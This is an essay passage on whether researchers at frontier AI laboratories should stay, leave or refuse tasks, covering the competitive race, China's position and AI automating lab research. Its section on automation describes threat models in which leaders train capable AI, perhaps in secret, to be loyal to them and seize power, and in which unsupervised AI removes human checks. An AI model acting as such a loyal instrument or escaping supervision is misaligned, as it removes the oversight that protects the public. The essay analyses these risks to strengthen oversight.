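The first premise is plausible, partly because so many developers believe it, and each can truthfully tell its staff that the others are not stopping. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, jokes that xAI was created to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind. If he is roughly right, the argument for joining the race has added developers to it. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned publicly that people could lose control of superintelligence. The statistician Will Fithian replied that Wang had not suggested that Meta would slow down, according to Common Dreams.

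### Whether a careful laboratory makes the outcome safer

People who make this argument usually have Anthropic in mind, and the evidence about it is mixed. Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies and gave up Pentagon business over its two limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that such choices were expensive, but he also sets out a critic's evidence on the other side. Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show its models were safe enough, and commented that "you can't do safety from second place".

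It also circulated a draft federal law that would have made it hard for the government to halt dangerous work. Officials would have had to prove an imminent risk of catastrophe to a court, and an order to stop would have expired after 45 days, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. A company whose staff stay because it is careful should not make it harder for others to stop it from acting carelessly.

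The second premise requires only that Anthropic be safer than whoever would otherwise come first. But its racing may make everyone else go faster, leaving less time for safety research. In an invented example, the risk of catastrophe is 40% if a careless company comes first, and a careful laboratory has an even chance of beating the others if it races.

| Risk if the careful laboratory is first | Average risk if it races | Racing still helps if the faster race adds less than |
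|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10 percentage points |
| 30% | 35% | 5 percentage points |
| 38% | 39% | 1 percentage point |

An employee therefore has to judge how much safer her company would be than its rivals and how much it speeds them up. She probably knows more than an outsider about the difference in safety. But she is likely to underestimate how much her company speeds up its rivals, because she sees its safety work every day and rarely sees a competitor bring forward a launch in response to it.

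Hubinger's admission also weakens the premise. A lead gives a laboratory more time, which helps only if the laboratory knows how to use it. Alexander put the general chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thought a really good version of his fallback plan would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces this exchange. Alexander's plan includes using AI to do much of the safety research. That could get more done in a few months than human researchers could alone, but it could also mean trusting systems that nobody yet knows how to check.

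Some critics object regardless of the odds. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it wrong in principle to help build something that might kill everyone, though he is not absolutist about such principles. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would do it. Vitalik Buterin argues that people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. By this test, he sees no practical difference between the careful laboratories' plan and an openly nationalist bid for dominance, since both groups think they are the good side and must get ahead. Alexander could reply that his first choice is a mutual pause, which a nationalist would not say. That reply is fair only if the companies he prefers would actually stop when offered one.

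People also disagree about whether a single laboratory should lead. Naam (2026) argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that several competing developers would be safer than one leader. He said he would reconsider if he came to believe that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Coxon and Hubinger believe this, so they have a reason to reject his view, but they still have to worry about what the people running the winning laboratory would do.

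High stakes do not settle whether a researcher should stay or leave. Cutting the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would save about 80,000 of the world's eight billion people on average. An effect of that size gives her a very strong reason to stay if staying reduces the risk, but an equally strong reason to leave if staying raises it. She can hardly measure an effect that small, so she will be tempted to assume that keeping her current job reduces the risk.

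### How close China is

If Anthropic alone stopped, another American company would be the first to take its place at the front. In November, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, matched Anthropic's latest on one index of general ability, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The argument about China matters mainly if all the leading American companies stop together, or if the United States stops them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by four months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months and warned against applying that estimate to other abilities. That month a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came within three points of the best American model on another index, though Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #177 Part 2*, thought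 its score probably overstated its abilities. Chinese companies may also have closed models that these estimates don't cover. This is good evidence that China is months rather than years behind, but it doesn't support a single figure for all the abilities that matter.

A short lead supports one premise of the argument for staying and weakens another. If the careful companies are four months ahead and pause for six, a rival that keeps going at the same speed will end up two months ahead, so stopping would hand over the lead. But a four-month lead also gives them at most four months for the safety work that was supposed to justify having a lead. With a two-year lead, they could do that work properly and would have much less reason to fear stopping.

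This assumes the rival would keep the same speed. Some American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. If Chinese companies are catching up partly by copying, they would slow down when there was nothing new to copy, and a faster American company would speed them up. Their speed also depends on chips. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the department tightened the rules on renting restricted chips abroad that month. Decisions like these affect China's position far more than one researcher's resignation does.

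The gap also isn't evidence of what China would do with a lead. A country can be close behind because it wants better factories, more exports or protection from American pressure. A country seeking decisive supremacy, a lead so great that other states could not resist it, would be a different kind of rival. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that people have overstated the race for this kind of supremacy. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping praised openness in AI and warned about losing control of it, but a speech is weak evidence of a government's plans. China's 2017 goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation is ambitious, but it is not a plan to dominate other states.

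A researcher who stays in the AI race because of China needs evidence of both China's ability and its intent. In the missile gap, Americans were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and they corrected the error by counting. Intent can't be counted or photographed, and a government with capable companies could change its aims within months. Preparing for that is reasonable, but fear of what China might one day want is a better reason to support inspections and export controls than to speed up work that could kill everyone. Coxon, who had heard the argument from inside, told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of China".

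### When AI does the research

Laboratory staff can put pressure on their employers because the employers need them. Wiblin argues that protests work partly because companies fear their staff will come to see them as the "bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. Companies may worry less about this if AI can do the staff's work. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

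*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make it easier to seize or abuse power. Until now, this has required the cooperation of many soldiers, officials, engineers and others, who could refuse, but advanced AI could do their jobs instead. The danger is greatest when a few leaders control the most capable systems and can train them, perhaps in secret, to be loyal to those leaders. A laboratory that has automated its own research would be well placed to do this because few employees would need to know. The argument applies as much to a president who controls a national AI project as to a chief executive.

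People were still needed in 2026. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led about a quarter of the work. The company used its own models to rate who had led each piece, and they may misjudge their own part. If Claude's share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach about three-quarters by August 2027, but two readings don't establish a trend. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra did worse than expected on safety research tasks. He also reports that a November study of how fast AI research is accelerating led several forecasters to expect dramatic changes in 2027, though he thinks some overreacted.

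The share of work that AI leads is also a poor measure of how much power the staff have lost. Suppose a fifth of a laboratory's researchers resign and nobody replaces them. If AI needs no supervision, the laboratory loses only a fifth of the work that people were doing. But if every AI-led project needs a human supervisor, and the remaining researchers have no time to take on more, the laboratory loses a fifth of all its work.

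| Share of research that AI leads | Research lost if AI needs no supervision | Research lost if it needs supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.8% | 20% |
| 26% | 14.8% | 20% |
| 90% | 2% | 20% |

Researchers therefore keep much of their power as long as the laboratory needs them to check and direct the AI. They could lose that power quickly when the laboratory stops needing them, or when managers decide to save time by leaving the AI unsupervised.

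### Refusing before it is too late

If researchers' power to halt a project is going to fade, those who mean to use it have less time to wait for better evidence. Suppose that a group of researchers can threaten to stop work only once. The threat has a 20% chance of halting the project now but only a 5% chance in a year. Halting the project does 100 units of good if it is harmful and 100 units of harm if it is beneficial. In a year, the researchers will know for certain which it is.

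If they are 70% sure that the project is harmful, acting now is worth 8 units on average and waiting is worth 3.5. If they are 55% sure, acting is worth 2 and waiting 2.75. The two options are equal at about 57%. If their power were not fading, waiting would be better at any level of doubt. So automation can justify refusing on weaker evidence than Rotblat had, but only if the group is more likely right than wrong.

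Refusal becomes less useful if the laboratory needs only a handful of people, and a resignation then may remove one of the last witnesses. The group would therefore do better to use its threat while it is still effective, and to demand something that will last after its members are no longer needed, such as outside inspectors with access to unreleased models or a law that lets regulators stop a dangerous training run. Pay rises or promises would be a poor use of the threat because managers can withdraw them. Coxon similarly urged researchers at the end of his thread to use the moment to demand different conditions. Lau and colleagues report that one member of Congress was adding audits of self-improving AI to a bill that November, so researchers had a specific law to ask for.

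Someone who stays can also refuse particular tasks. An engineer might agree to improve a model's reasoning but refuse to remove the step where a person approves its experiments, or to train it to obey one executive without question. Managers could give the task to someone else, or eventually to Claude, but their request would give her something much more specific to report than Coxon's fear that his company might one day cut corners.
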